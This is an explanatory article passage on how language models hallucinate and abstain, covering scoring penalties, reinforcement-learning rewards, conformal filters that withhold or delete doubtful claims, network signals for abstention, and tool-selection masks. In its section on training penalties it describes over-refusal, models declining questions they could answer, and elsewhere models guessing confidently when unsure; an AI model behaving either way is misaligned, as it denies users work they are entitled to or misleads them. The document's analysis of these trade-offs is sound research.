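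We can't tell from these figures whether the newer model knew less or abstained more. In a 2026 rerun, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. They then told both models always to give their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower score had come from abstaining. The instruction also nearly quadrupled its hallucination rate, from 20.8% to 76.7%, without changing the model's size or knowledge.

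GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have answered incorrectly. The instruction made it attempt about 62 more questions in every 100, but it gained only about six correct answers from them.

They also tested a simple way to make a model more cautious. The model answers a question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results on SimpleQA, with error rates calculated from the published scores.

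| Model | Right | Right with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but it always lowered accuracy. With Grok 4, it removed 32 wrong answers and 13 right ones per 100 questions. For all four models, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

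Stating the scoring rule in the question also helped. With a penalty of 1 and no consistency check, it raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. The models abstained more as the required confidence rose, but not nearly enough, which suggests they overestimated their chances of being right.

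Kalai and colleagues report that the check improves scores at every stated penalty, including zero. But at zero they used a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The result at zero therefore doesn't show that a model can abstain without lowering its score when only accuracy counts.

### Rewarding abstention in training

A developer can also use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce high-scoring kinds of output. If only right answers score points, a randomly guessed birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so training slowly moves probability from abstention to dates. If wrong answers also lose a point, a random date scores about −0.995 on average, and training moves probability from dates to abstention. Because the reward depends on whether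 this particular model was right, it avoids the problem with copying "I don't know" from training text, which reflects what other people knew.

The choice of penalty determines how many useful answers the model gives up. Suppose it faces 1,000 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 400 of them, 60% on another 300, and 5% on the last 300. If it knows these chances and training works perfectly, the results are:

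| Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 575 | 425 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 560 | 140 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 380 | 20 | 600 |

Raising the required confidence from 0 to 0.5 avoids 285 wrong answers but loses 15 right ones. Raising it again to 0.75 avoids only 120 more wrong answers and loses 180 more right ones. A model trained with too high a penalty for wrong answers would refuse many questions it could probably answer, which is known as over-refusal.

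Real models don't estimate their chances of being right this precisely. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that train models to abstain, using either example answers or reinforcement learning. It also cites large evaluations in which even leading models failed to abstain reliably, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning consistently solved the problem.

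A small model may even find it easier to recognize its limits. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can say so, but one that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough to answer. This may help explain why some tiny models have very low conditional hallucination rates.

### Setting a limit on the error rate

Instead of retraining a model, a developer can put a filter around it that withholds doubtful answers. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing how strict the filter should be. It uses a set of questions with known answers, and it doesn't require the model's own probabilities to be accurate. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply it as follows:

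1. The model answers the question with greedy decoding, then writes ten more answers with random sampling.
2. The same model judges how many of the ten agree with the first answer. This number is the score.
3. The system gives the first answer if the score is at least λ, and otherwise abstains.

To choose λ, the developer runs the system on n calibration questions. Let W(λ) be the number of these that it answers wrongly when the threshold is λ. For a target error rate α, the developer picks the smallest λ for which

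(W(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration questions and a target of 10%, the system may answer at most nine of them wrongly. If requiring six matching answers leaves 11 errors and requiring seven leaves eight, the developer chooses seven.

The extra 1 in the formula counts the system's answer to the next user's question as wrong. Even then, at most 10 of the 100 questions have wrong answers. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of getting a wrong answer is at most 10%. The formal condition is that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

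The guarantee limits only the hallucination rate across all questions, including those the system declines to answer, so a system that attempts 100 of 1,000 questions and gets all 100 wrong still meets a 10% target. It also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration questions, so an unlucky set can produce a higher rate.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro. The questions in one dataset are about when someone could have visited a place, given where other people saw them during the day. With a 10% target and 3,200 calibration questions, the system answered 8.2% of test questions wrongly and abstained on 11.7%. When they scored answers by text probability instead of agreement, the error rate was similar (8.4%), but the system abstained on 21.9%. Many answers in this dataset are long, and the probability of a long text depends heavily on its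 length and wording. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores worked about equally well.

The measured error rates also depend on the grader. For the long answers, the model itself compared each response with the correct one, and the researchers calculate that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than measured.

### Deleting doubtful claims

If a model declines to write a whole biography because one date is doubtful, the reader loses the rest of it too. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a system that splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score, deletes those that score too low and joins up the rest. If the town where Abraham Lincoln was born is uncertain, for example, the answer can still give the state, Kentucky.

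Suppose a short biography makes four claims:

| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was a painter | 0.95 | Yes |
| She was born in Austria | 0.90 | Yes |
| She studied in Graz | 0.60 | No |
| She won a prize in 1974 | 0.30 | Yes |

To remove the false claim, the system has to delete every claim with a score of 0.60 or lower, which also removes the true claim about the prize. This biography's safe threshold is therefore 0.60.

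The developer finds the safe threshold for each of n calibration answers and sorts the thresholds from lowest to highest. For a target error rate α, the system uses the threshold in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 answers and a target of 10%, that is the 90th threshold. A new answer's safe threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so there is at least a 90% chance that the chosen threshold is high enough to remove every false claim from that answer.

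Mohri and Hashimoto applied this to GPT-4. The share of answers with no false claims rose from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for questions people typed into a search engine, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems. The system kept most of the original claims.

Deleting claims is less suitable for reasoning, where one step often depends on another. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that the original method scores each claim independently. The method could therefore delete a step in a calculation but keep a later step that makes no sense without it.

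### When do the guarantees fail?

An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so a system can meet any target by deleting every claim. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested claim removal on models that received a relevant text with each question. They found that at strict targets, many of the filtered answers were empty or contained too little information to be useful.

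The usual measure hides this because it counts empty answers as correct. Suppose that 40 of 100 filtered answers are empty, and 50 of the other 60 contain only true claims. By this measure, 90% of answers are correct, but only 83% of the non-empty answers are free of errors. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the share of answers that aren't empty, and whether what remains after filtering is enough to answer the question. They also found that small models built to check whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as general language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

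The guarantees also assume that users' questions resemble the calibration questions. Chen and colleagues found that claim removal could miss its target when the questions changed or when misleading material was present. *CARE* (2026) reports better results for a system that uses a related method to limit omissions from medical summaries. In 20 tests, a threshold chosen on one dataset was used on another, with a target failure rate of at most 15%. The failure rate stayed within the target in 19 tests and was 15.5% in the other. But the thresholds were already stricter than necessary, which left room for the change. The paper still recommends recalibrating for each new use.

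Even when the questions match, an average can hide large differences between topics. If a system errs on 5% of 900 questions about famous people and 55% of 100 questions about obscure ones, its overall error rate is 10%. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that provides guarantees for separate groups of questions.

Errors that the model makes with high certainty are a more serious problem. If a model gives all 365 dates equal probability, there is about a 3% chance that at least one of ten further samples will match its first answer, so a filter based on agreement will catch nearly every guess. If earlier training has put a probability of 0.9 on one arbitrary date, about nine of the ten will match, and the guess will look like knowledge. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that a filter of this kind can't detect such errors. These errors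 also occur with facts that a model can recall correctly in other settings, as the high-certainty errors on trivia questions show.

The conformal guarantee still holds when the model is confidently wrong, but the system may have to answer "I don't know" much more often to meet it. If confident errors make up 5% of the answers to the calibration questions, they account for half of the errors allowed by a 10% limit, so the system has to be stricter about the other answers. If they make up 20%, the system can stay within the limit only by requiring so much agreement that it also rejects many correct answers.

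### Does the network contain a better signal?

A model might contain information about whether it can answer a question, even if its output doesn't show it. Nguyen and colleagues looked for this information in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definite answer and questions about texts that lacked the necessary information, along with similar answerable questions.

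They divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", and all other tokens. Before the model wrote anything, they subtracted the highest score (logit) among the abstaining tokens from the highest among the others. A positive difference means the model is inclined to answer. For one unanswerable question, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had a difference of 3.25, which makes the most likely answering token about 26 times as probable as the most likely abstaining one. The sign of the difference correctly predicted whether the models would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

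The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models had relevant information. But it was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to 41% for a Gemma model with 4 billion. In all five model families, the larger of the two models was better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions.

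To find where the decision comes from, the researchers put an adjustable gate on each part of the network and trained the gates to favor answering when the question had an answer and abstaining when it didn't. They then added pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them all. A part whose gate stays open despite the pressure to close promotes answering, and one whose gate stays closed despite the pressure to open promotes abstention. Only about 5% of the parts in a typical model fell into either group.

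The parts of the network that promote answering tended to come earlier than those that promote abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the tendency to answer builds up first and that the later push towards abstention is often too weak to reverse it. But one result doesn't fit neatly with this conclusion: removing the parts that promote answering made models answer more often, apparently because the same parts help to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

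Strengthening the parts that promote abstention mostly replaced one kind of error with another. At moderate strengths, models tried to answer fewer unanswerable questions (20%, down from 30%) but declined more answerable ones (42%, up from 32%).

A small classifier that used the activity of these parts decided correctly whether to answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models themselves, and reduced wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. The same kind of classifier got only about 69% right when it used randomly chosen parts instead, so the selected parts do seem informative. The best rival method, which uses much more of the network's activity, reached about 79%. On two datasets that the classifier hadn't been trained on, its advantage over the models' own decisions fell to about 7 percentage points.

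These results show that models can abstain more accurately without becoming more cautious overall. But the study covers only questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information. It doesn't test whether the same signal would detect wrong answers to questions that have a right answer, such as the date of a stranger's birthday.

### Can a model still abstain when a mask limits its answers?

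The schema that forced a model to name a birth year caused hallucinations by not allowing it to answer "unknown". Allowing such an answer is necessary but may not be enough. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this on software that chooses a tool, such as a weather service, to handle a user's request. The model had to name one of ten tools, or answer "None" if none was suitable.

Lee paired each of 200 requests with two lists of tools, only one of which included a suitable tool. Three Qwen3 models answered in English and Korean, either freely or with a mask that permitted only the ten tool names and "None". The table shows how the mask changed the share of correct decisions, in percentage points.

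| Model | Language | No suitable tool | Suitable tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6 billion | Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7 billion | English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7 billion | Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4 billion | English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4 billion | Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

The mask made models better at choosing a tool but often worse at declining to choose one, even though "None" was always available. One possible reason is that the mask permits only one of the many ways a model can decline. Suppose a model would begin with "There" (as in "There is no suitable tool, so None") with probability 0.55, the name of a weather tool with probability 0.30 and "None" with probability 0.15. With greedy decoding, it would begin with "There" and decline. If the mask removes "There", it would choose the weather tool instead.

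A mask also stops the model from explaining itself, so Lee added a test in which the model wrote freely but had to stop after one line. When the smallest model was tested in Korean, stopping early reduced correct abstentions by 20.0 points, and adding the mask restored 19.5. Comparing only free and masked answers would have suggested that neither change mattered. The 4-billion-parameter model's large gains in choosing tools came mostly from stopping early, probably because its longer explanations named several tools, which the scoring program counted as wrong.

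The mask helped mainly by making answers readable. Compared with the one-line answers, it corrected 698 abstentions, and in 545 of these the unmasked output had no readable answer. Lee concludes that the mask repairs output without improving the model's judgment. The experiment tested only three small models and one program for enforcing the mask, so the size of the effect may be very different in larger systems.
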